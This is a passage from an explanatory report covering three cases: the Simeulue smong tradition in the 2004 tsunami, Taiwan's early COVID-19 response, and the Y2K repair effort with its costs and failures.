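Running uphill also disrupted people's lives only briefly. The farmers near Pinatubo had to leave their animals and crops for weeks, while the families near Sineubuk went home after a few days, once the large aftershocks had died down. Suppose an adult loses three days' work to each false alarm and would lose 20 years' work, or about 6,000 working days, by drowning. By the cost-loss rule, running is worthwhile if the chance of a deadly wave is above 3 / 6,000, or one in 2,000. These figures are invented and count only lost work, but they show why people could sensibly run after every strong earthquake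 even if hardly any of them caused a tsunami.

### Was it the story or the hills?

The best reason not to give the tradition all the credit is that the tsunami was easy to escape on Simeulue. Taipei Times (2005) reported that the island's hills stand close to the coast, while people on broader coastal plains elsewhere had few places to run. Much of the island also faced a smaller wave than the mainland, where the water reached 35 m above sea level at Lhoknga, near Banda Aceh.

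McAdoo and colleagues compared the island with Jantang, a mainland community on the coast of Aceh province.

| Place | Distance from epicentre | Time from shaking to wave | Height of the water | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langi, northern Simeulue | 40 km | 8 minutes | 10 to 15 m | None of about 800 people |
| Southern Simeulue | Over 100 km | About 20 minutes | About 3 m on average | Few |
| Jantang, mainland Aceh | 225 km | 20 minutes | At least 19 m in one spot | Reportedly over half of about 10,000 people |

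Langi is the most useful comparison with Jantang because the wave there was also very high and residents had less than half as much time to escape. If a low wave were the main reason the island's people survived, we would expect deaths at Langi. Hills alone do not explain the difference either, since Jantang also had them.

People in Jantang had no reason to go up the hills. None of the four survivors interviewed there had known about tsunamis or connected an earthquake with danger from the sea. Four people are a small sample, but their account of what happened next is plausible. The approaching wave sounded like gunfire or explosions, and Aceh was in the middle of a conflict between the Indonesian army and the separatist Free Aceh Movement. Residents were used to gunfights and stayed indoors, as they usually did. The separatists were also known to be in the hills, so people might have hesitated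 to go there even if they had recognised the danger. People on Simeulue had little to lose by running uphill, partly because the island had avoided most of the fighting.

Gaillard and colleagues used questionnaires and interviews to compare three ethnic groups: the people of Simeulue, the Acehnese in Banda Aceh, and the Minangkabau in Meulaboh, a town on the mainland's west coast. The islanders detected the tsunami very early and escaped to the mountains, while the two mainland groups did not expect it. The researchers attribute the gap between 44 deaths on Simeulue and about 170,000 on the mainland to behaviour, which they trace to differences in culture, history, politics and the armed conflict, and not to the nature of the hazard. That goes too far, because the water rose much higher on parts of the mainland. The two totals also exaggerate the difference in risk because the populations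 were very different in size.

The people of Simeulue and Banda Aceh differed more in what they did after the earthquake than in where they were when it struck. In ADRC's surveys, 45% of respondents on Simeulue were at home that Sunday morning, compared with about 52% in Banda Aceh. But some people in Banda Aceh who had been out went home after the earthquake to check on their families.

PreventionWeb reports that Almahdi, a student from Simeulue, was standing on a high bridge in Banda Aceh when the earthquake struck and the water drew back. He shouted "Smong!" and told everyone to run, but the people near him did not know the word and looked at him as if he were mad. This is a single anecdote, but it is close to an ideal comparison because they all saw the same signs in the same place, and only he knew the smong story. Knowing it might still not have saved many of the others, because Banda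 Aceh lies on a low floodplain and had few places to run to.

McAdoo and colleagues also suggest that the islanders' cooperation helped. They describe a marble game in which children choose the easiest targets for their opponents, and connect this with Islamic ideas of community. The mainland is just as Muslim, so religion alone cannot explain the difference. Nobody tested whether more cooperative villages escaped faster.

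The most convincing explanation is that the hills made escape possible and the story led people to use them in time. A refuge is of little use when nobody knows to go there, as at Char Khali, where the cyclone shelter in the middle of the village stood empty during Cyclone Sidr.

It is harder to establish how many lives this saved. If half the residents of Langi had died, as reportedly happened in Jantang, the toll there would have been about 400. Most of the island faced lower waves, but many people lived close to the water. In ADRC's survey, 329 of the 500 houses stood within 100 m of the sea. If half the island's population had been within the wave's reach and 5% of them had died, the toll would have been almost 2,000. Both proportions are guesses, and some people would have run anyway when they saw the water coming. Still, the 1907 death toll gives some support to the claim in McAdoo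 and colleagues' title that the oral history saved thousands.

### Weak shaking and a large wave

A rule based on strong shaking fails when a weak earthquake causes a large tsunami. Seismologists call such events tsunami earthquakes. The fault slips slowly at shallow depth near the ocean trench, which can displace a lot of water without shaking the land very hard.

A tsunami earthquake struck the Mentawai Islands, about 600 km southeast of Simeulue, at 21:42 on 25 October 2010. Its magnitude was about 7.7, and the fault took around 125 seconds to break, according to *The 25 October 2010 Mentawai tsunami earthquake* (2011). *Tsunami source of the 2010 Menawai, Indonesia earthquake* reports tsunami heights between 2.5 and 9.3 m, measured at eight places on two of the islands. Martin and colleagues cite a maximum of 17 m. More than 500 people died.

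Mentawai islanders had felt stronger earthquakes in 2007 and 2009 that brought no significant tsunami there, so when a weaker one came in 2010, many saw no reason to leave. According to a summary of one field survey on Grantome, a database of research grants, some residents fled only when they heard the wave coming in the dark. The summary attributes this to a lack of tsunami education as well as the unusual earthquake. The islanders had not grown up with smong, so the 2010 tsunami did not directly test the tradition, but people following a rule to run only after violent shaking would probably have stayed too.

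The 1907 earthquake was itself of this kind. Martin and colleagues found that two large earthquakes struck that day, about 53 minutes apart. A Dutch administrator on Nias described a long, weak earthquake around midday, then three waves, and only later a violent earthquake that wrecked houses. A newspaper reported shaking in Sinabang, on Simeulue, that did no damage. According to the Earth Observatory of Singapore, people came to remember the two earthquakes as one. If that is right, the rule that saved the islanders in 2004 might not have saved their ancestors in 1907, because the violent shaking probably came after the wave. The history is not quite settled, since some versions of the legend do not mention severe shaking.

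Martin and colleagues believe that the part of the fault that broke in 1907 could produce another tsunami earthquake, of magnitude 7.7 or more, with too little shaking to make people on Simeulue run. They recommend teaching people to leave after long shaking, even if it is gentle. A one-minute threshold would have applied in places where people felt the Mentawai earthquake for several minutes. But frightened people are poor judges of time, and in some places in the Mentawai Islands nobody felt the earthquake, so people there would still need an official warning.

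### Is the tradition still passed on?

The islanders now have their own memories of a tsunami, and the United Nations gave them an award for disaster reduction in 2005. But The World reported in December 2024 that residents were trying to keep the tradition alive, which suggests they no longer expect it to survive without effort. Memories of 2004 may help sustain it for now, but some adults are already too young to remember that year. Asking schoolchildren what they would do after two minutes of gentle shaking would test the tradition better than asking about a violent earthquake, for which most could probably give the right answer.

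Rahman and colleagues found that people in mainland Aceh had begun to adopt the word, so someone shouting "Smong!" from a bridge in Banda Aceh today would be more likely to be understood. In a flat city, people also need to know where to go. *Surviving a Tsunami*, a booklet of lessons from Aceh and southern Java, includes advice on climbing tall buildings, water towers and trees.

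## Why did Taiwan respond to COVID-19 so early?

Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan for pneumonia on 31 December 2019, the day China told the World Health Organization (WHO) about an unexplained outbreak in the city. Taiwan confirmed its first case three weeks later. The usual explanation for this early response is that Taiwan had learned from SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a deadly pneumonia that spread from China in 2003. It had used those lessons to create laws, stockpiles and a command centre, whereas people on Simeulue had passed on the memory of an earlier disaster in a story. Experience with SARS does seem to explain much of Taiwan's speed, but it was not enough on its own, since Canada had also had SARS and acted later.

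### The hospital outbreaks of 2003

At first Taiwan seemed to have SARS under control. Its hospitals treated the first 23 probable patients in negative-pressure rooms, where ventilation keeps contaminated air from leaking out. Taiwan had 764 of these rooms, according to *Control Measures for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS) in Taiwan*. Then a laundry worker at Heping, a municipal hospital in Taipei, caught the virus and kept working with diarrhoea and worsening pneumonia. *SARS in Healthcare Facilities, Toronto and Taiwan* (McDonald, Simor and colleagues, 2004) links at least 137 probable cases to him and the hospital, including 45 among healthcare workers. Patients who moved from Heping to other hospitals started new outbreaks. On 24 April the authorities sealed Heping with about a thousand staff, patients and visitors inside.

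Slow classification of patients made the 2003 SARS outbreak worse. Hsieh, Chen and Hsu (2004), in *SARS Outbreak, Taiwan, 2003*, found that most patients were already ill and in hospital before officials reclassified them from suspected to probable cases. In the meantime, they could infect others. Some travellers also hid where they had been to escape quarantine, according to *Enhancing Data Linkage to Break the Chain of COVID-19 Spread*.

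McDonald and colleagues count 668 probable SARS cases and 72 deaths in Taiwan, with more than half of the infections linked to healthcare. *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* (Lin, Braund and colleagues, 2020) gives 346 cases and 37 deaths. The lower figures probably leave out patients whose laboratory tests did not confirm SARS.

### What Taiwan changed

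Several reforms dealt with these faults. In 2004 the government opened a National Health Command Center to connect central, regional and local authorities. In an outbreak it can activate a Central Epidemic Command Center, which coordinates the ministries. *Potential lessons from the Taiwan and New Zealand health responses* (Summers, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) explains that a 2007 disease-control law let officials obtain information that might help contain an epidemic. Doctors would no longer have to rely on patients to report their travels honestly.

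Airports kept the infrared thermometers they had installed during SARS. *Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan* (Wang, Ng and Brook, 2020) reports that by January 2020 the government also had 44 million surgical masks, 1.9 million of the tighter-fitting N95 masks and 1,100 negative-pressure rooms. The number of rooms had risen 44% since 2003. The surgical masks would have lasted about a month at the normal demand of 1.3 million a day, so the stockpile gave the government time to increase production but could not have supplied the country through an epidemic.

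### A post at two in the morning

At 2 a.m. on 31 December, a user called "nomorepipe" posted on PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board, that a SARS-like disease was spreading in Wuhan. An hour later a doctor at the Taiwan Centers for Disease Control (Taiwan CDC) shared the post in a chat group, where the agency's deputy chief, Lo Yi-chun, saw it because he could not sleep.

Central News Agency's *How an online post forewarned Taiwan about COVID-19* (2020) describes why Lo believed the post. It included a chest scan, a hospital test result and a screenshot of messages from a doctor, later identified as Li Wenliang, warning his colleagues about seven SARS-like cases. Lo suspected that Chinese doctors were trying to share their findings without the government's knowledge.

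Lo's sleepless night probably gained Taiwan only hours, because Wuhan's health commission announced 27 cases the same day. Taiwan CDC's response to that announcement mattered more. According to Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare (2019), China's disease-control agency forwarded the announcement to Taipei that evening, and the announcement reported no obvious spread between people. Taiwanese officials boarded planes from Wuhan anyway. *The facts regarding Taiwan's email to alert WHO to possible danger* (Taiwan CDC, 2020) explains that the agency acted on the assumption that the disease was spreading from person to person.

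Taiwan CDC also emailed WHO that day about at least seven cases of "atypical pneumonia", adding that the Chinese authorities did not believe it was SARS. Taiwan and the United States later accused WHO of ignoring a warning of human-to-human transmission, The Hindu reports. WHO replied that the email did not mention such transmission, which the published text confirms.

Taiwan CDC answers that people in China commonly use "atypical pneumonia" to mean SARS, and that its mention of isolated patients would have alerted any public health professional. That is a fair reading, but a warning that is only implied is easier to overlook. The agency says it could not be more definite because Taiwan had no cases yet.

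### What officials knew, and what they did

Two Taiwanese experts, Chuang Yin-ching and Hung Min-nan, visited Wuhan from 13 to 15 January. Taipei Times reported that they learned 30% of the patients had had no direct exposure to the seafood market where the outbreak seemed to have begun. A Chinese official also told Chuang that the virus was probably spreading between people, according to *Taiwanese official reveals China suspected human to human transmission by January 13* (Smith, 2020).

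Taiwan CDC wrote in April that the visit had established human-to-human spread, but its statements at the time were more cautious. *New coronavirus spread between married couple* (Lee, 2020) reports that the agency called such spread likely on 15 January. The next day, the agency announced only that limited spread "cannot be ruled out" (Taiwan CDC, 2020). Officials were therefore still uncertain when they took the first legal steps.

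| Date | What officials knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December | At least seven cases in Wuhan, then 27; China had found no obvious spread between people | Checked passengers on direct flights from Wuhan before they got off |
| 5 January | The cause was still unknown | Extended checks to anyone with symptoms who had been in Wuhan in the past 14 days, and tested suspected cases for 26 viruses |
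| 15–16 January | Spread between people was likely; Thailand and Japan had cases with no link to the market | Required doctors to report suspected cases within 24 hours, gained powers to quarantine people and raised the travel alert for Wuhan |
| 20–21 January | The virus was spreading in Chinese communities; Taiwan had its first case | Activated the epidemic command centre and advised against travel to Wuhan |
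| 23–24 January | Wuhan was in lockdown | Barred Wuhan residents and banned mask exports |
| 27–30 January | Taiwan had nine cases, one of them caught locally | Linked travel records to insurance records and monitored quarantined people by phone |
| 6–7 February | A cruise ship that had called at Taiwan had an outbreak on board | Barred Chinese nationals and foreigners who had recently been in China, Hong Kong or Macau; began rationing masks |
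| 19–21 March | Travellers from Europe and North America were bringing in many cases | Barred most foreigners and required 14 days' quarantine for all arrivals |

By 16 January inspectors had checked 2,845 passengers and crew on 26 flights. Thirteen had symptoms, but Taiwan had found no case of the new virus. On 20 January a 55-year-old woman arriving from Wuhan reported a fever and cough at the airport and went straight to hospital, where doctors confirmed Taiwan's first case. The checks took few enough resources that Taiwan could continue them for three weeks without finding a case. But they could not detect infected people who had no symptoms, and officials in December could not have known how common such infections would be.

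Taiwan's single national health insurance scheme helped doctors find cases among people who had already entered the country. Nearly everyone belongs to the scheme and carries its card. On 27 January the insurance and immigration agencies combined their records in one day, so doctors could see whether a patient had recently been to China. By 18 February every hospital, clinic and pharmacy had access to patients' travel histories.

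Taiwan CDC also used the insurance records to find 113 people with severe respiratory illness who had tested negative for influenza, and tested them for the new virus. One man tested positive and died the same evening. He had no known link to another case, but contact tracing found three infected relatives.

The government used the same cards to ration masks. From 6 February each cardholder could buy two masks a week for NT$5 (about $0.17) each. People whose card numbers ended in an odd digit could buy them on three days of the week, and those with even digits on another three. Soldiers worked on the production lines, and output rose to 5 million masks a day by 17 February.

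Taiwan also made at least one serious mistake. On 31 January it let passengers from the cruise ship Diamond Princess ashore for a day, and many people on the ship were later found to be infected. Officials published a list of 50 places the passengers might have visited and asked people who had been near them to watch for symptoms. None of the contacts turned out to be infected, which was partly luck.

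### Which measures mattered?

Wang, a Stanford health researcher, and two colleagues listed at least 124 actions that the command centre took between 20 January and 24 February. The list includes border controls, the questioning of suspects over a toilet-paper rumour, and a plan to punish people who sold masks in claw machines. It does not estimate the effects of these actions, although the paper is often cited as evidence of why Taiwan succeeded. Wang and colleagues published the paper on 3 March, when the pandemic had barely begun in most countries, and did not know whether Taiwan could keep up such intensive measures.

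In *Comparison of Estimated Effectiveness of Case-Based and Population-Based Interventions on COVID-19 Containment*, Ng, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the effects by fitting a transmission model to Taiwan's contact-tracing data and estimating the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows when this number is above 1 and dies out when it stays below 1.

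| Measures in place | Reproduction number |
|---|---|
| None (assumed) | 2.5 |
| Isolating cases, tracing their contacts and quarantining them for 14 days | 1.53 |
| Masks, hygiene and physical distancing | 1.30 |
| Both sets | 0.85 |

Neither set of measures alone would have contained the virus. Contact tracing was not enough because about 55% of transmission happened before the infected person had symptoms, and patients entered isolation an average of five days after their symptoms began. Influenza data support the finding that public behaviour mattered. Within a month of Taiwan's first COVID-19 case, the estimated reproduction number for severe influenza fell from 0.87 to 0.27, and influenza declined earlier that winter than in the previous two. Some of the caution came from the public rather than the command centre. Lin and colleagues report that people rushed to buy masks even though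 Taiwan CDC was advising that healthy people needed them only in hospitals and crowded, enclosed places.

The model has two important limits. Taiwan acted too quickly for anyone to observe how the virus would have spread there without controls, so Ng and colleagues took the starting reproduction number of 2.5 from other places. They also left out border control, the earliest part of Taiwan's response. Their results still suggest why border control was useful. If the reproduction number is 0.85, each infected traveller who enters leads to about seven cases in total, including the traveller (1 / (1 − 0.85)), so keeping one out prevents several more infections.

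A rough calculation also shows the value of acting early. In Taiwan, people fell ill about six days after the person who infected them. If each person infects 2.5 others, an uncontrolled outbreak grows about 25-fold in three weeks (2.5 to the power 3.5). A country that starts its controls three weeks after the virus begins to spread therefore has about 25 times as many infections to trace as one that starts immediately.

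By 30 November 2020, Taiwan had recorded 679 cases and 7 deaths among almost 24 million people. By 4 February 2021, it had recorded 919 cases and 9 deaths, according to *Sources of COVID-19-Related Information in People with Various Levels of Risk Perception*. Taiwan confirmed no locally acquired cases for 253 days, from April to December 2020, and never had a national lockdown.

### Canada and New Zealand

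If SARS explains Taiwan's success, other places with bad SARS outbreaks should also have done well. *Enhancing Data Linkage* argues this about countries that had more than 100 SARS cases and a death rate above 10%. But Canada meets both criteria, since McDonald and colleagues count 375 probable and suspected cases and 44 deaths in the Toronto area alone.

| | Taiwan | Canada | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
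| SARS deaths in 2003 | 37 to 72 | 44 in the Toronto area | None |
| First COVID-19 case in 2020 | 21 January | 25 January | 28 February |
| Border closed to most foreigners | Mid-March | Mid-March | Mid-March |
| Lockdown in spring 2020 | None | Closures by province | Seven weeks, nationwide |
| COVID-19 deaths per million by the end of August 2020 | 0.3 | About 240 | 4.4 |

The death rates for Taiwan and New Zealand come from Summers and colleagues, and Canada's is a widely reported round number.

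Canada had also drawn lessons from SARS. It founded a national public health agency in 2004, and the SARS Commission, a public inquiry, advised officials to take precautions without waiting for scientific certainty. But Canada did not act on these lessons in time, and in early March 2020 the federal government still rated the risk to Canadians as low. One difference may be that SARS in Canada mostly affected Toronto, while 84 hospitals across Taiwan had admitted SARS patients. Canada's long land border with the United States would also have made early controls harder.

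All three governments closed their borders to most foreigners within days of one another. Taiwan gained its lead earlier, by screening arrivals, barring travellers from particular places and tracing contacts.

New Zealand had not had a SARS epidemic, and its pandemic plan dealt only with influenza and aimed mainly to slow the spread. By late March cases were rising quickly, and the government changed course and ordered a strict lockdown, which eliminated local transmission by May. New Zealand's first case came five weeks after Taiwan's, so it had more time to learn from what was happening in China and Europe. The comparison suggests that experience with SARS helped Taiwan act early and avoid a lockdown, but was not necessary for eliminating the virus.

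Summers and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and attribute the difference mainly to the institutions Taiwan had built beforehand. Some of these researchers had worked on the responses they were assessing, so they were not entirely independent.

### Borders, distrust and leadership

Being an island made it easier for Taiwan to screen arrivals, but Britain, also an island nation, had 621 deaths per million by the end of August 2020. Taiwan was also unusually exposed, with about 850,000 of its citizens living in China and 2.7 million visitors from the mainland in 2019. An early model predicted that Taiwan would import the second-most cases of any place outside China. Politics may have reduced that risk, because Beijing stopped issuing individual tourist permits for Taiwan in August 2019.

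Distrust of Beijing is a good explanation for the first day's decisions, because officials acted as if China's reassurance might be wrong. The New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, adds that Taiwan had to rely on itself because it was not a member of WHO. Distrust is hard to separate from the experience of SARS, though. Taiwanese officials had a general political reason to doubt Beijing, but China had also concealed the extent of the SARS outbreak in early 2003.

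Political leadership probably mattered more later. Taiwan CDC's staff took the first steps within hours, but barring travellers just before the Lunar New Year holiday was costly and needed political support. The vice president, Chen Chien-jen, was an epidemiologist who had become health minister during the SARS outbreak. The health minister in 2020, Chen Shih-chung, gave daily briefings, and in a mid-February poll more than 80% of respondents approved of his handling of the crisis. This public approval may have helped persuade people to comply with quarantine, but the fines of up to NT$1 million may have helped too.

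### The outbreaks of 2021 and 2022

In May 2021 the virus began to spread widely in Taiwan for the first time. *Lessons learned from Taiwan's response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Hsieh, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) describes signs of complacency by then. The government limited restaurants to takeaway and suspended religious gatherings, but again avoided a full lockdown. The restrictions brought the outbreak under control within months, though hundreds died. Taiwan had recorded 853 deaths by 25 March 2022, according to *The Collateral Effect of COVID-19 on the Epidemiology of Airborne/Droplet-Transmitted Notifiable Infectious Diseases in Taiwan*.

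Few people had been able to get vaccinated before the outbreak. Taiwan gave its first doses to healthcare workers on 22 March 2021, and its first Moderna batch, in June, contained only 150,000 doses. The government accused Beijing of obstructing a deal with the German manufacturer BioNTech, which Beijing denied. Critics in Taiwan blamed slow purchasing. Taiwan's success against the virus may also have made vaccination seem less urgent, since hardly anyone there knew someone who had died of the disease.

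The largest wave came in 2022, as the government relaxed its controls and the Omicron variant spread. By the end of that year, COVID-19 had killed 65.8 people per 100,000 in Taiwan, compared with 61.5 in South Korea and 45.0 in Japan. About 15,500 people in Taiwan had died, roughly 95% of them after late March 2022. Hsieh and colleagues blame both the lack of a clear plan for moving from containment to living with the virus and the vulnerability of elderly people.

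Some of the people Taiwan's early action protected in 2020 died later, which weakens the claim that it saved nearly all of them. But the two-year delay was still valuable. Taiwan's death rate from 2020 through 2022 was about the same as Britain's for the first eight months of 2020. About 9 million people in Taiwan had confirmed infections by the end of 2022, and 0.17% of them, or about 15,000, died. If the same number had been infected before vaccines existed and 0.5% had died, the toll would have been about 45,000. The 0.5% is an assumption, so this comparison gives only a rough estimate of the delay's benefit.

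### Privacy

Taiwan's methods required the government to know a great deal about people's movements. Officials used the phones of quarantined people to check that they stayed at home, and police looked for those who did not. In February 2020, Taipei's city government published the names of three people it could not find. *Containing COVID-19 Among 627,386 Persons in Contact With the Diamond Princess Cruise Ship Passengers* describes how, after the ship's visit, officials used digital records to trace 627,386 people who might have been near the passengers. The search intruded on the privacy of all these contacts and found no infections among them.

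Lin and colleagues, who include two Taiwan CDC officials, reply that the system had limits. Other departments could send specific information to the insurance database but could not take health records out of it, and the agencies could share data only to fight the epidemic. From May 2020, restaurants and other venues that collected visitors' details could keep them for no more than 28 days. Supporters can also argue that lockdowns elsewhere restricted people's freedom more than data sharing did in Taiwan.

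These replies are more convincing for the emergency than for the years after it, because people are tempted to use a database for other purposes once it has proved useful in a crisis. In August 2022, in a case about using the same insurance records for research, Taiwan's Constitutional Court ruled that the law did not adequately protect people's right to opt out. It gave the government three years to fix this.

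## Was the Y2K repair effort necessary, and why was it finished on time?

The Y2K bug, also called the millennium bug, was a fault in many computer programs that stored only the last two digits of the year and so could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. Unlike Taiwan's officials, who had to act against a disease they could not yet identify, computer owners knew what the fault was and when it would cause failures, but often not which of their machines had it. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing and replacing systems, mostly in the late 1990s, and few serious failures followed on 1 January 2000. People still disagree about how much harm the repairs prevented.

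### A subtraction that goes wrong

Suppose a program calculates a customer's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For someone born in 1965, it gives

in 1999: 99 − 65 = 34

in 2000: 00 − 65 = −65, instead of 35

One program might stop when it calculated an age of −65, another might reject the customer, and a third might ignore the minus sign and use a plausible but wrong age of 65. Date comparisons also failed, so a card valid until 2000 could appear to have expired in 1900.

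Leaving the century out of dates made sense in the 1960s, when data was often kept on 80-column punched cards and computer storage was very expensive. Few programmers expected their work to last until 2000. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress in 1998 that he had written such programs and been proud of the space he saved.

Thomas, who led international Y2K consulting at Deloitte for several years, describes several related faults in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). The clocks in some personal computers would jump back to 1980. Some programs would leave out 29 February 2000, because their programmers knew that years ending in 00 are usually not leap years but didn't know that every fourth one is. Others used the year 99 to mark the end of a file and could go wrong in 1999. The most alarming predictions concerned embedded systems, the small computers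 inside lifts, pumps and factory machines, because owners often had to replace faulty ones.

### How owners repaired their systems

An organisation first needed a list of its systems, and many had none. Thomas once addressed 60 IT directors from one large British group, and none was confident that they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. Programmers had made undocumented changes over the years and then left.

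The most thorough repair was to expand every year to four digits. This removed the ambiguity, but programmers had to change the programs, the stored data and every other system that exchanged dates with them.

A cheaper method, called windowing, kept the two digits and added a rule for choosing the century. Under one such rule, a program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. It then calculates the right age for the customer born in 1965, 2000 − 1965 = 35. But it reads a birth year of 1915 as 2015, and in 2020 it reads the current year as 1920. Windowing therefore only postponed some failures. Connected systems also had to use the same rule, even if they belonged to different companies.

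Many companies replaced their old systems instead of repairing them. Suppliers and consultants often recommended this because it was more profitable for them. Companies tended to add new features at the same time, which made the projects more likely to overrun.

*Reflection on Y2K* (Young, 2000), an account by a manager of two Y2K projects, reports that testing took between 50% and 80% of the total effort. Staff tested almost everything, including parts they had not changed, in case they had missed something. They could also turn a clock forward and watch what happened. When Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system shut down and nobody could enter or leave.

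### Why early warnings had little effect

The American computer scientist Bob Bemer warned about two-digit years in the 1970s. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, writes that the story had circulated since the 1980s as folklore among people interested in computers, but that politicians took little notice until the late 1990s. Quiggin, an Australian economist, had argued in the press before 2000 that people were exaggerating the danger.

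Waiting to fix the problem was reasonable at first. In 1975, the storage needed for four-digit years was expensive, and a program's owner would probably scrap it before 2000. Many programs survived much longer than expected, but managers still had little reason to repair them. Repairs brought in no revenue, and a manager who paid for them in 1988 might have changed jobs long before anyone benefited. Young found that companies also assumed their newer systems were safe, but he came across one written in 1999 that still used two-digit years.

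The people who understood the fault usually did not control the budget. In a British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995, 70% of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15% of senior managers. Only 8% of the organisations had carried out a full audit. One exception was the New York Stock Exchange, which had finished a seven-year, $30 million repair programme by the end of 1996.

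### What made directors pay attention

The deadline was the same for everyone and nobody could postpone it. But many failures came earlier, because programs that calculated future dates had to handle dates in 2000 before that year began. A program that looked ten years ahead would encounter the fault in 1990, and one that looked a few days ahead would encounter it in the last week of 1999.

In the late 1980s the British retailer Marks and Spencer reportedly rejected a delivery of tinned meat because its computer read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900. In 1992 a school in Minnesota invited Mary Bandar, aged 104, to join a class of four-year-olds, because subtracting the last two digits of her birth year from those of the current year (92 − 88) gave an age of 4. Later failures cost more, such as when about 10% of the machines that read Visa cards could not handle cards expiring after 1999. Visa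 asked banks to stop issuing those cards for a time, and later prepared to fine banks whose machines still failed.

Auditors gave directors a reason to deal with the fault. By 1997 most audit firms had told clients that the auditors would need assurance about critical systems before approving accounts on the basis that the business would continue. In Young's experience, some companies did not start repairs until their directors learned that they could be personally liable for damage, and a few needed pressure from federal examiners.

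The US Securities and Exchange Commission reminded public companies that anti-fraud rules covered their Y2K disclosures. It also took action against brokers that failed to report how ready they were. Companies had been reluctant to share information in case someone used it against them in court, so an October 1998 law limited their liability for statements made in good faith. A second law, in July 1999, was meant to discourage frivolous lawsuits.

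### Who was in charge?

In February 1998 President Clinton created a council, chaired by John Koskinen, to coordinate repairs. The head of each federal agency was responsible for that agency's systems, and Representative Stephen Horn published quarterly report cards on the agencies' progress. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, says the committee's 35 hearings and hundreds of letters helped move responsibility in companies from technical staff to top managers. That shift was still incomplete in February 1999, when the committee complained in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that boardrooms still saw Y2K as a purely technical matter.

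Britain's Conservative government prompted the creation of Taskforce 2000 in 1996 to raise awareness of the Y2K problem among companies. The Labour government elected in 1997 added a second body, Action 2000, whose budget grew from £1 million to £17 million. In 1998 the government also set aside £70 million to help smaller businesses develop the skills to repair their systems.

International coordination came late. About 120 countries sent delegates to a United Nations meeting in December 1998, and Koskinen later said probably half of them "weren't sure why they were there". In February 1999 the International Y2K Cooperation Center opened under UN auspices, with World Bank funding. It had no power to order repairs, but it connected national coordinators and circulated technical advice. More than 170 countries sent delegates to the next UN meeting, in June, and nearly all had a serious national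 programme.

### Why the work was finished on time

The Y2K repairs were finished on time, which is surprising because large software projects often run late. Young gives all the credit to employees who worked long hours. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) puts more weight on better tools. In 1996, repairs to mainframe business software cost an estimated $1 to $2 per line of code, and people expected a shortage of programmers to push this above $4 by 1998. Instead, it fell to a few cents as automated tools improved. Young found that the tools did less than advertised and left more manual work than planned, but they probably still helped late starters a great deal.

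The deadline also forced owners to choose what to repair. Most organisations started with critical systems and left minor ones for later. Many used windowing. According to the Senate committee, most fixes outside the United States involved setting clocks back to an earlier year. Toronto abandoned its bus-schedule information system rather than repair it. Companies also put extra staff on duty for the night and prepared to run some operations by hand. Critical services were ready on time, although many systems still needed permanent repairs.

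### What did it cost?

Nobody used a common method to add up the spending, and the estimates vary widely.

| Spending | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, private sector only | $200 billion | Reported by the International Y2K Cooperation Center |
| Worldwide | $300 billion | Gartner, a research firm |
| Worldwide | $320 billion | International Data Corporation (IDC), a research firm |
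| Worldwide | $500 billion | A Newsweek journalist |
| United States | $100 billion | US Commerce Department |
| United States | $134 billion | IDC |
| United States | $150–225 billion | Gartner |
| US federal government | $8.3 billion | US Office of Management and Budget |
| Australia | A$12 billion | Official estimate |

Thomas gives a worldwide cost of $300 billion to $500 billion but warns that this range is "not well evidenced". One common method was to count a dollar for each line of code, which would overstate the cost of work done after prices fell. Quiggin suspects the Australian total is also too high. Some of the money bought equipment that owners would have had to replace within a few years anyway, so the extra cost of Y2K was smaller than the gross figures.

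### What failed in 2000

The failure that most clearly harmed people was at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England. Its software used blood-test results, a pregnant woman's age and other information to estimate the chance that her baby would have Down's syndrome. From 4 January 2000, it miscalculated the women's ages. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports that 150 women, most of them over 35, were told their risk was low when it was high. Four gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others made late decisions to have abortions.

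Staff noticed that the results looked odd but thought the mix of women being tested had changed. The official inquiry found that the service's past success had made staff overconfident. According to The Independent, a routine audit uncovered the error on 24 May. Thomas credits the discovery to a health visitor who noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome, but the dates make this unlikely. Women usually had the test between the 14th and 18th weeks of pregnancy, so even those tested in the first week of January would not normally have given birth before June.

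Most other known failures were brief or trivial. Wind-shear alarms failed at six American airports, and technicians restarted them all within just over two hours. A South Korean court summoned 170 people to appear in January 1900. A New York video shop billed a customer $91,250 for a 100-year film rental. Because of a faulty Y2K repair, the Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two to three hours, and for several days afterwards it received only a trickle of data from five satellites. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, many other attempted fixes also introduced new bugs.

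There were certainly more failures than the public heard about, since companies had no reason to publicize their mistakes. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the International Y2K Cooperation Center's website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. But a long power cut or a bank collapse would have been hard to hide, so under-reporting mostly affects the count of small failures.

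### Quiggin's case against the spending

Quiggin's main evidence is that places that did little about Y2K fared about as well as places that did a lot. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to stay away from the country around New Year. Much of eastern Europe almost ignored the problem, and many small businesses and schools in English-speaking countries did nothing, but neither they nor Italy had serious trouble.

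He concludes that most organisations should have chosen "fix on failure", repairing faults only after they appeared, as they did with other bugs. In his view, only critical systems that had to run continuously needed repair in advance. He attributes managers' decision to do otherwise to their incentives. Someone who recommended waiting would get little credit for saving money and might face a lawsuit if anything broke. Recommending that everything be checked carried almost no risk, since a quiet New Year would look like proof of success.

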